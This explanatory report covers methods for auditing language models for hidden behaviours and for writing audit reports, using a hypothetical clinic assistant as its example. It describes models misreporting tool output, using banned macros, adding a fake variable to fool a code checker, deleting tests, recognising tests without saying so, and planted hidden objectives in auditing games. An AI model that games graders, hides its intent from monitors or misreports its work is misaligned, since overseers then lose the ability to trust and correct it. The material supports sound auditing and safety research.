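The method worked well on a fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation, the explanations referred to Russian before the user mentioned vodka, the only obvious cue. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five transcripts, each with an answer in a different language, the explanations mentioned that language long before the model began to write in it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

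The researchers suspected that someone had translated training prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to look for hints of a user's "real" language. The researchers searched the training data and found such pairs. These exist whether or not the autoencoder's text was accurate, so they are much better evidence than the text alone. Retraining the model without them would be an even stronger test of the cause.

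An oracle would have been less useful here because nobody would have thought to ask it whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker. Even if someone had, the question would have suggested the answer.

### A tool result that the model ignored

Opus 4.6 also sometimes misreported what its tools returned. In one test, a user gave it a sum whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a code tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy.

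The autoencoder's text suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later returned to that answer. An attribution graph supported this. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the question, and it outweighed a feature for numbers ending in 92 that came from the tool's output.

The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave the misreported answer. The team concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. That conclusion is less secure, because the graph confirms where the number came from but not what the model intended.

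Researchers can also test an explanation by editing it. In another experiment, the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation of one token, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. This produced odd answers more often than random steering did, although the edit did not tell the model to give an odd number.

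This is good evidence that the activation influenced the choice. Šekrst and Geld point out that it does not show the activation was a belief about rewards, since a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards one kind of answer could respond to steering in the same way. The behaviour was also fragile, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

### Unwritten reasoning about a grader

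A more worrying example comes from the training of Claude Mythos Preview, which was told to complete a task without macros, Python or scripts. It used macros anyway and put an unused variable, "No_macro_used=True", at the top of its code. It wrote nothing about being graded, but the explanations of its internal activity at those tokens included "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics" and speculation about what the grader would check.

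The variable itself is evidence of an attempt to mislead a checker, which is an obvious reason for including a false variable that had no function in the program. The autoencoder's text makes that explanation more likely, but an auditor could also have reached it by reading the code carefully.

The text contributed more in the case where Mythos Preview deleted a test file and no sparse autoencoder feature for grading was active. References to a grader appeared at about 10% of the tokens, including "worry about 'penalized for deleting tests'". Anthropic was inclined to trust the signal because it recurred so often. The system prompt had mentioned a reward, so some thought of grading would be unsurprising. Anthropic did not test in either case whether these internal references to a grader affected what the model did.

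Bazzani and Mossing report that researchers found similar unwritten reasoning during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, on prompts that did not mention grading.

### Measuring unwritten test awareness

To estimate how often Opus 4.6 recognises a test without writing that it does, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and generated an explanation for each token. A grader model checked the explanations for direct references to a test or benchmark, and one reference was enough to count the transcript as test-aware. Two of the researchers checked 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%.

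They applied the measure to seven tests of alignment and nine of capability, and to real use as a control. In the control, the grader flagged 2 of 50 coding transcripts, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. The team treated this 4% as a rough noise floor, the rate to expect when nobody is testing the model. The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it might be in a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives some of the individual figures:

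| Source of transcripts | Share with signs of test awareness |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems | 26% |
| Test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Real conversations on claude.ai | Under 1% |

Anthropic examined automated audits of Mythos Preview one turn at a time, reading the activation just before each response began. It first removed scenarios that openly mentioned testing or monitoring. Of the remaining turns, 83.0% contained no sign of test awareness and 9.4% were ambiguous. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a web page that transcribes Anthropic's chart, awareness appeared only in the activation in 6.5% of turns, only in the model's writing in 0.8%, and in both in 0.3%. An auditor who read only the text would have missed most of the awareness that the two methods detected.

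The higher figure for Opus 4.6 (26%, compared with 6.5% for Mythos Preview) does not show that it was more aware. Checking 50 tokens gives the tool 50 chances to flag something. If it raised a false alarm at one token in 1,000, it would flag 4.9% of transcripts when checking 50 tokens in each, and 9.5% when checking 100.

### False alarms

A noise floor based on 50 transcripts is uncertain, since 2 flags out of 50 are consistent with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%. The control for Mythos Preview was larger, covering about 2,700 turns of real coding work, of which seven (0.3%) showed signs of test awareness.

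Ordinary coding is an easy control, however, because alignment tests tend to involve shutdowns, crimes or people in danger, and a tool might associate any dramatic situation with a test. Anthropic acknowledges that false alarms could be more common in real use when the stakes are high. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues included a harder control, using real conversations that Anthropic's systems had flagged for harmful content or attempts to get round the model's safeguards. Measured awareness was low in those conversations too.

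The clinic's auditor would need an equally demanding control, one that compares test emergencies with real emergencies from the logs. Suppose the tool flagged 40 of 500 test emergencies, 30 of 500 real emergencies and 3 of 500 real questions about appointments. Comparing the tests only with the appointment questions would make the assistant seem to recognise tests. But the tool flagged test emergencies only two percentage points more often than real ones, a gap chance could easily produce, so most of the signal would come from the subject of chest pain.

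### Three ways of validating the measure

Nobody can observe directly whether a model has recognised a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead changed conditions that ought to make recognition more or less likely, and checked whether their measure moved in the expected direction:

- **Tests against real use:** measured awareness was higher in many of the evaluations than in real conversations.
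- **Steering:** adding a test-awareness direction to the activations raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure, even on tests where the model never mentioned being tested.
- **Realistic rewriting:** Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to resemble real requests. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from a chemist who wanted help identifying a compound. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

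These results make it unlikely that the measure is random. Šekrst and Geld accept that it tracks some difference between tests and real use, but argue that the difference could be the artificiality of the prompt or the format of a benchmark. An activation that represented "this looks like an exam question" would respond in the same way to all three changes. The objection is plausible, since a probe meant to detect test awareness can end up detecting exam layout instead. Auditors could test this objection by running the autoencoder on real requests rewritten in exam format.

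Some explanations included the benchmark's name, which is far more specific than a format, but this may not answer the objection. The verbaliser is a copy of the same model and could infer a famous benchmark's name from an activation that contains only its subject matter. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a verbaliser could infer more than the activation contains. Anthropic's probe for Mythos Preview provides little reassurance because its scores agreed only weakly with the autoencoder's.

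The measure is also uncalibrated, so a result of 20% does not mean that the model was 20% sure of being in a test or that it recognised the test 20% of the time. On a test that gave Opus 4.6 an opportunity for blackmail, measured awareness was lower than the awareness the model expressed in its text. The sample of 50 tokens mostly missed the short passages in which the model mentioned a test, and even the tokens next to those passages showed no sign of awareness. The figures are therefore best used to compare conditions, such as two drafts of the same test.

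Asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test takes less work, but the model may then notice clues it missed during the conversation, and its answer may not be honest. Anthropic has kept measuring test awareness in newer models and reports that Claude Mythos 5 still shows significant rates of test awareness and reasoning about grading, some of which the model does not write out.

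### Choosing the layer and the tokens

An autoencoder usually reads one layer, and the information an auditor wants may be in another. In Anthropic's auditing game, an autoencoder trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint revealed the central motive, but one trained on a layer two thirds of the way through never mentioned it. Bazzani and Mossing found that the choice of layer also mattered for autoencoders on the open model Qwen3-8B. For six models with a secret word, their standard autoencoder revealed the word more reliably when they gave it activations from an earlier layer than the one it had trained on. A version that read 28 layers at once did better on these models.

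More training does not always help either. All the measures of usefulness rose during the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the text named a plausible method for a maths problem less often and became a worse guide to when a book was written. Neither longer training nor the new designs helped with deciding whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. The activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. An auditor can find out what it would have done by removing the hint and asking again.

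The choice of tokens matters because the tool is slow. It writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. For the hypothetical clinic, explaining every token in 3,000 replies of 300 tokens each would require generating 450 million tokens. Explaining one token per reply would require 1.5 million, but might miss the relevant tokens.

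In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens made a secret word harder to find, because the signal was concentrated at the start of the reply. It made invented facts easier to detect until the averaged span grew longer than the invented passage. The clinic's auditor could therefore average over a sentence when checking for made-up advice, but should read single tokens near the start of the reply when looking for something the model might be withholding.

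## Choosing tools by whether they help auditors

A tool can do well in its developers' tests without helping auditors. To find out whether it helps, researchers need a model with a fault that they know about and the auditors don't. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden fault, other teams try to find it, and the researchers compare how often those teams succeed with different tools.

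### The game with four human teams

Marks and colleagues ran the best-known auditing game at Anthropic and described it in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Their model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, had learned to exploit systematic errors in reward models, which score a model's answers during training in place of human raters.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how the researchers planted the objective. The researchers first trained the model on text that included invented documents about a fictitious University of Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as liking recipes that include chocolate and disliking advice to visit a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. They left out the other five as a check, because a model that also acts on preferences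 it never practised has probably adopted a general aim of pleasing reward models rather than just a set of separate habits.

Three of the four teams found the hidden objective, which shows that an audit can succeed but is weak evidence about which tools helped. With only four teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from 19% to 99%, and no team could play again once it knew the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that success in this game depended crucially on access to the training data, which contained the invented documents. The auditor of the hypothetical clinic assistant would probably not get that access from the model's developer.

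Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B so that others could practise auditing it. Asking the original model to write the user's next message revealed something about reward models in 1.2% of samples, and asking it to continue a text about "the assistant" did so in 11.4%. Neither of these black-box techniques worked on the new model after the team trained it to resist questioning.

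The team also found a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature that activated when the model exploited a preference, for example by adding needless decimal places or recommending a film. But in the original Llama model, it mainly responded to chemistry and other technical text. An auditor who didn't already know the answer might have ignored the feature, and the team did not run a game to test this.

### Replacing the teams with AI agents

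AI agents can play the same game many times without remembering the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent solved the original game in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings reduced this problem and raised the figure to 42%. Both the interpretability tools and the data search were key to winning. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

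In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the game to test natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in text. To win, the agent had to do more than list the model's odd habits. It had to establish that the model knew it was exploiting documented errors in reward models. Agents with an autoencoder could do this without access to the model's training data. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in the model's answer, and found that the autoencoder's text described the habit as a known reward model bias. The autoencoder's own training text contained none of the invented documents, but the autoencoder started as a copy of the audited model, which had already been trained on them.

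SAEs did not reliably help in any configuration. They had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected those habits. In the 2025 version, agents had succeeded with an SAE trained on the invented documents and failed with one trained without them. The successful SAE may have worked mainly as a complicated way to search for incriminating text.

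An ordinary search could work even better. Agents that could search only the early training text often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately, and the autoencoder gave them no further benefit. Agents that could search all the training data did worse because they assumed the fault came from later training and mostly looked there. The autoencoder did help those agents. It did not significantly increase the number of odd habits agents found, so its main contribution was connecting a habit to a motive.

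### AuditBench: 56 models with 14 behaviours

A single planted objective is a narrow test. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of teaching the model to hide them. Some behaviours are conspicuous, such as flattering every user. Others appear only in particular contexts, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback.

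Half the models learned their behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned from 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which the model had behaved that way. At first, the models often confessed when asked, so the researchers trained half of them on transcripts with the confessions rewritten. They trained the other half with KTO, a stronger method that also penalised the original confessions.

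The auditor is an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the audited model and set its system prompt, and in most configurations it gets one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must offer ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another model counts the run as a success if any of the ten is right. This criterion is generous, because an auditor with one correct guess would still have to rule out nine wrong ones. For each tool, the agent made 16 attempts on each audited model, or 896 in total.

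| Tool added to chat | Runs in which the agent found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user persona sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of Petri's automated audits | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. In text completion, the model continues plain text outside the chat format. In user persona sampling, the model writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the auditor supplies the first words of the model's answer. "Scaffolded" means that a separate model writes many varied inputs and returns all the results to the agent. Without scaffolding, the three techniques did no better than chat, at 34.5% to 35.0%.

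The results for white-box tools depended on how the models had been trained. With the weaker training against confession, the five white-box tools raised the success rate on average from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that learned from documents, but left it at about 34% on models that learned from demonstrations. With the stronger training, white-box tools did worse than chat alone by 3.5 percentage points on document-trained models and 3.8 on demonstration-trained models.

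Honesty steering, which pushes the model's activations towards honest answers, lowered these averages. It scored 11 points below chat on the document-trained models where white-box tools helped most, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51%. That is an improvement, but scaffolded text completion reached 86.6% on the same models.

No tool helped much on the hardest models, which had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training. The average success rate on these models was 22.2%. Nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and the best tool beat it by only 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which of the models tested most resembles a commercial model with a real hidden motive, so a tool that works on only one kind of model is a risky choice.

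### Why good evidence may not help

Some tools produced relevant evidence that did not lead the agent to the right answer. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three causes.

The agent may use the tool too little or use it badly. In two thirds of the runs where plain text completion was available, the agent never tried it. When it could prefill answers, it often chose words that the model would probably have said anyway. Scaffolding helps because it varies the inputs without relying on the agent to do so.

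A tool can also distract the agent from a better approach. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to follow up Petri's suggestions, such as self-preservation. Agents with the summaries found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone, but found the animal welfare behaviour in only 37, compared with 60. Honesty steering, by contrast, often led models to admit to faults they didn't have.

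Finally, the agent has to turn the evidence into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The SAE showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked only general questions about puzzles and code. SAEs were more useful with the model that opposed AI regulation. Their features led the agent to ask about AI policy, and it succeeded in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1. But activation oracles succeeded in 14 runs, and scaffolded prefilling and text completion in 15 each.

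### Studies with human auditors

Human auditors can be better than agents at noticing what matters in a large amount of evidence. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave one experienced researcher five models to classify. Three had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and two were benign. The researcher had two hours to work with about 2,100 transcripts produced by Anthropic's version of Petri, and classified all five models correctly. The chance of doing this by tossing a coin for each model is 1 in 32.

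Petri's overall reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The summaries of individual transcripts had almost always flagged the sabotage, but this evidence disappeared when the software combined thousands of summaries. If ten transcripts out of 2,100 scored 10 and the rest averaged 3, the average would be 3.03. The researcher caught the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. The clinic's auditor should do the same, whatever the average is. This was still an easy case, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide.

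AI assistance can also make people less careful. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, asked 71 people to look for failures in AI shopping assistants, with and without AI help. The help included suggested attacks, automatic failure detection and a draft report. It raised the average success rate of attacks from 4.0% to 14.2% and broadened what individual auditors tried. But auditors often accepted the detector's assessments and the draft reports with little change, and the suggestions sometimes narrowed what they tried next. An auditor can reduce this risk by writing down their own judgement of each reply before seeing the detector's.

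Neither study compared human auditors with and without interpretability tools, so most of the evidence on those tools comes from agents. Agents are an imperfect substitute for people. Anthropic found, for example, that its agents sometimes lost track of a long investigation in ways a person would not.

### CHIVE and behaviours that nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues tested three interpretability tools on mistakes that models make without anyone training them to. Their software, CHIVE (August 2026), runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and looks for unexpected behaviour. An agent then edits the prompts to look for the cause.

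The misread code described earlier came from CHIVE. Gemma 3 27B gave a function's output range as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min", and renaming them cut the errors from 26 in 30 replies to 1. Other names that suggested a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also triggered the mistake.

CHIVE turns such experiments into prediction questions. A second agent, the predictor, reads the original conversation and estimates the probability that an edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers use only clear cases, in which the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points or by no more than 15. If an interpretability tool helps explain the behaviour, a predictor with the tool should predict more accurately than one that sees only the conversation.

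None of the tools helped. The table gives the AUROC on 1,294 questions about Gemma, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

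The result was the same for a second model, Qwen3-8B. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

The tools changed between 8% and 16% of Opus 4.8's answers, so the predictors were not simply ignoring them. But the tools' outputs almost never connected the edited feature to the behaviour, though they usually mentioned both. Of the 479 questions in which the edit mattered, only 3 came with an autoencoder description stating that one caused the other. In one case, Gemma requested data on a Twitch channel, "xqc", that the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's text referred to famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

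CHIVE let the predictors read activations but not change them or edit the prompt, because either would have let them run the experiment, or something close to it, instead of predicting its result. The null result therefore does not apply to steering. It also covers only three activation-reading tools, and only behaviours that occurred in at least 30% of replies and had a cause that a prompt edit could isolate. An auditor who can edit the prompt can find such causes without an interpretability tool. Interpretability tools are most valuable for questions that no prompt edit would settle, such as whether unspoken awareness of a test drove a behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues nevertheless regard the tools' failure as a bad sign for those harder cases.

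Karvonen and colleagues also question how much the tools help auditors think of hypotheses. When Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, researchers used autoencoder text to find the faulty training data. Karvonen's team described that behaviour and three others to two older Claude models, without mentioning the causes. In every case, the right cause was among a model's first three guesses at least 60% of the time. Auditors could therefore start by asking a model for ten possible causes, which takes little effort.

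### Are planted behaviours too easy to find?

The three tools that failed on CHIVE had all helped in some auditing games. Karvonen and colleagues suggest they helped there because training a model on one narrow behaviour leaves unusual traces in its activations. If a model has a secret word, an auditor can look for a concept that is active although nothing in the conversation mentions it. When a model misreads "max" and "min", the cause is already in the prompt, so nothing looks out of place. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge in ordinary training.

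This is a serious objection to using auditing games as evidence for white-box tools. But CHIVE isn't necessarily a better guide to hidden motives, because its behaviours are natural but not hidden. No benchmark tests whether auditors can find a motive that arose naturally and that the model conceals. The objection also does little to excuse the poor results of white-box tools in AuditBench, where the artificial traces should have helped them.

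### Detection by limited fine-tuning

A newer method tries to detect a hidden behaviour by measuring how easily a model learns it. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train a model on a few hundred blatant examples of the behaviour but update only a random fraction *p* of the trainable parameters. They then compare the result with training all of them:

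*R* = (behaviour score after training a fraction *p*) / (behaviour score after training all)

A model that already has the behaviour should reach a high *R* with few parameters. The auditor repeats the test with a control model or behaviour, because a high *R* might otherwise only mean that the behaviour is easy to learn.

Kane and colleagues trained five small models to misbehave only when the system prompt implied that nobody would review their replies. Ten black-box attacks could not distinguish these models from well-behaved controls. Limited fine-tuning distinguished all five, even though its examples did not include the triggering prompt. It also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B, using examples related but not identical to the hidden behaviour. The researchers chose those seven partly because they displayed their behaviours clearly, which may have made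 the test easier.

The method also worked on natural behaviours. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes falsely claims to have run code, but only on prompts that are hard to find. With 5% of the parameters, *R* was 0.64 for this behaviour. It was 0.00 for lashing out in anger and for recommending hard drugs, which an extensive search had never found in the model.

The auditor still has to suspect a particular behaviour and write examples of it. The method doesn't reveal what triggers the behaviour or how often it occurs, and it can fail if *p* is too large or too small. Kane and colleagues did not establish its error rates or compare it with other methods in a realistic audit. Auditors therefore have reason to search harder for the trigger after a positive result and to keep searching after a negative one.

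### Which tool to try first

The best first choice of tool depends on what the auditor can access. The access levels below are from Charnock and colleagues, with training data added because few auditors receive it at any level.

| Access | Try first | Then |
|---|---|---|
| AL1: messages and replies | Many varied inputs written by a separate model | Prompt edits, to find the cause of any failure |
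| AL2: some internals and fine-tuning | The same, with prefilling and text completion if the developer allows them | Limited fine-tuning for a specific suspicion |
| AL3: full activations | The same black-box tools | A natural language autoencoder or activation oracle for leads, then steering to test them |
| Training data, at any level | A search of the early training text, then a separate search of later training | An autoencoder, if the searches find nothing |

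Auditors with more access have more options, but black-box tools are still generally the best place to start because they have the best record and take less work to set up. Honesty steering is a poor choice at any level of access. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are worth trying if the developer already has one, but the evidence doesn't justify training one for an audit.

Editing the prompt was enough to find the cause of the hypothetical clinic's antacid failure. It would be worth auditors' time to negotiate for white-box tools if the assistant gave good advice in every test but bad advice to patients, and no prompt edit explained the difference.

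## Writing the audit report

The auditor of the hypothetical clinic assistant now has a failure rate, a suspected cause and the results of an experiment that tested it. The health regulator, the clinic's insurer and the clinic's patients can judge the auditor's conclusion only from the report, so it needs to include what the auditor did, which version of the assistant they tested and what they didn't check.

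### What readers need

A report should begin with the exact configuration and the dates of testing. Even experienced evaluators can omit the exact configuration. After METR published its evaluation of GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR confirmed in an online comment that the team had tested gpt-5-thinking, and agreed that it would have been good to specify this. The report should then give the criteria, with the definitions that the auditor and the clinic agreed on before testing. Without these definitions, a reader can't tell whether "see your doctor if it continues" counted as a failure.

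Readers also need to know what access the auditor had, because it determines what the auditor could check. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they relied solely on Anthropic's internal report and that their review was "relatively lightweight". Where they agree with Anthropic, they are therefore accepting its reasoning without having confirmed the underlying evidence.

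The methods section should give sample sizes and the wording of any questions, because readers can't assess a survey from its result alone. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, it found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of Anthropic's case was a survey of how its staff used the models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of the number of people who answered, the coarseness of the questions and the way Anthropic had framed them.

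A report can be short and still be clear about its limits. METR (2026) described its tests of Claude Mythos 5 before release in only a few paragraphs. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found that these were not enough to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but added that a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

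The report should describe tests that found no failures in as much detail as those that did. Suppose clinicians read the assistant's replies to 150 emergency messages in Spanish and found nothing wrong. The true failure rate for Spanish speakers could still be as high as 2%, which is 20 times the clinic's limit, so writing "no failures in Spanish" without saying that only 150 replies were checked would mislead readers.

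The auditor should also list unfinished checks. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic dropped one planned check midway. The check concerned how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR disclosed that the check was dropped, although it had reached no conclusion on it.

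The same assessment is a useful example of how to disclose conflicts of interest. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising a company's redactions could affect its future access. Readers of the clinic assistant's audit report would want to know that the clinic paid for the audit and whether the auditor hopes to sell the clinic the repairs.

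The auditor should put the developer's or operator's response beside each finding, so that readers can see which facts are disputed. The auditor should also disclose any changes made after the client read a draft. Jurkovic and colleagues report that they made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic, and that none of these altered their conclusions.

### One finding, written twice

A finding about the cause of a failure usually mixes evidence of different strengths. If the report keeps the kinds apart, a reader who distrusts the explanation can still use the observation. For the invented clinic assistant, the antacid failure might appear like this:

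| Part of the finding | Entry |
|---|---|
| Criterion | The assistant fails to advise urgent care in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations where a user reports emergency symptoms. The advice must come in the first reply after the user mentions them. |
| Configuration | Model version 4.2, system prompt of 3 March, leaflet set 17, filter rules 9. All the clinic's files had the same hashes on the first and last days of testing. |
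| Observed | The auditor replayed 3,000 emergency messages, drawn at random from those in two months of logs. A grader model flagged 42 replies, and clinicians confirmed 12 of them as failures. That is 0.4%, with a 95% interval of 0.2% to 0.7%. The grader catches about 80% of known failures, so the best estimate is 0.5%, or 10 patients a month. In nine of the 12 failures, the assistant recommended an antacid. |
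| Severity | Critical, the highest of four grades, because the advice could delay treatment for a heart attack. |
| Suggested by an explanation tool | In the message "burning in my chest since I climbed the stairs", an attribution tool gave "burning" the highest score. This suggested that the model misreads the word. |
| Confirmed by a separate test | The auditor fixed the leaflet by hand and sampled 100 new replies to each of the nine messages. With the heartburn leaflet, 612 of 900 replies recommended an antacid. With the chest pain leaflet, 71 did. In the stairs message, replacing "burning" with "pressure" while keeping the heartburn leaflet made little difference (82 and 78 replies out of 100). |
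| Not established | The cause of the other three failures. The word "burning" could also have a direct effect of up to about 15 percentage points. |
| Recommendation | Repair the retrieval, then test at least 3,750 new messages. |
| Clinic's response | The clinic accepts the failure rate but disputes the severity, because the app always displays the emergency number. The auditor kept the grade because a patient who has just been advised to take an antacid may not call it. |

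If someone later discredited the attribution tool, only one row of the table would have to change.

A poor version of the same finding is shorter and sounds more confident:

> The assistant occasionally misinterprets chest pain. Our analysis shows that the model focuses on the word "burning" and confuses heart attacks with heartburn. Accuracy on emergencies was excellent, at 99.6%. The clinic should consider a more capable model.

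The accuracy figure is correct, but the clinic's criterion requires more than 99.9%, so the assistant failed in at least four times as many conversations as the clinic allows. "Occasionally" is too vague for a failure that affects about ten patients a month. The second sentence presents the tool's suggestion as an established cause, which leads to the wrong repair, because a more capable model would still receive the same heartburn leaflet and the same instruction to answer from the leaflets. The paragraph also gives no version or sample size, so nobody could use it to check whether a repair had worked.

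### Model cards, system cards and risk reports

Most public information about the safety of language models comes from documents that the developers write themselves. An early example is the model card, which Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 as a short document to accompany a trained model, with its intended uses and its performance for different groups of people. Developers now publish much longer documents about their safety tests when they release a model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that these are called model reports, model cards or system cards.

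A risk report covers a period rather than a single release. Anthropic's second, from August 2026, covers February to July in 186 pages and is organised by threat model, meaning a way AI could cause serious harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, highlights its results for an unreleased system called Model 2, which scored 62.8% on a test of whether it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. A reader who relied only on documents about released models would not know that Model 2 existed.

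Risk reports can also correct earlier ones. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers and revised its earlier assessment of chemical and biological risks.

| Document | Usual author | Main subject | What a reader may still lack |
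|---|---|---|---|
| Model card, as proposed in 2019 | Developer | One model's uses and performance | Tests of the product built around the model |
| System card | Developer | Safety tests of a new release | Enough detail to judge the tests |
| Risk report | Developer | Risks and safeguards across several models | The private evidence behind the ratings |
| Audit card | Evaluator | The context of an evaluation | The full results |
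| Audit report | Auditor | Evidence and findings against agreed criteria | Anything the client withheld |

The August report shows why it matters who writes the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares its public and private versions. The public version described the speedup from AI as significant but below a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was consistent with that number, but few readers would have guessed it, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

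An outside reviewer can expose differences between the redacted and unredacted versions of a report by reading both. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR had also received both redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

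### Reporting standards

*Audit Cards* (Staufer and colleagues, 2025) aims to make audit reports easier to compare by standardising how evaluators describe their process, so that readers can see the results in context. For example, an audit card would help a reader notice that one of two similar scores came from a week of black-box testing and the other from two months inside the company. The proposal draws partly on half-hour interviews with people who design evaluations and write them up.

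*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin and colleagues, 2025) is more detailed but narrower. It sets out 28 criteria in six categories for reporting tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons, and gives examples of excellent reporting. Developers can use it as a checklist, and outsiders can use it to assess published reports. It was written because many evaluation reports leave out information that third parties would need to vouch for their quality.

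*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compared three reports on leading models from spring 2025 with STREAM's criteria. The developers published these reports before the standard existed, so the comparison shows what they chose to disclose without it, not whether they would comply with it.

This kind of checklist measures how much a developer discloses. A developer could satisfy every criterion by fully describing a badly designed test, though an expert reader could then see the flaws. STREAM's criteria also don't cover medical advice. The clinic's auditor could use the same approach by writing a checklist before testing begins, before anyone knows which details would be convenient to leave out.

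### What redaction statements reveal

Some evidence will stay secret in most audits of commercial systems. A redaction statement lets readers judge how much the missing evidence matters. The weakest statements are general, such as "This report omits some confidential information". For the clinic assistant, a useful statement might be: "The filter's supplier asked the auditor to omit the rules that blocked four replies about overdose. The auditor read the rules, and Finding 2 depends on them."

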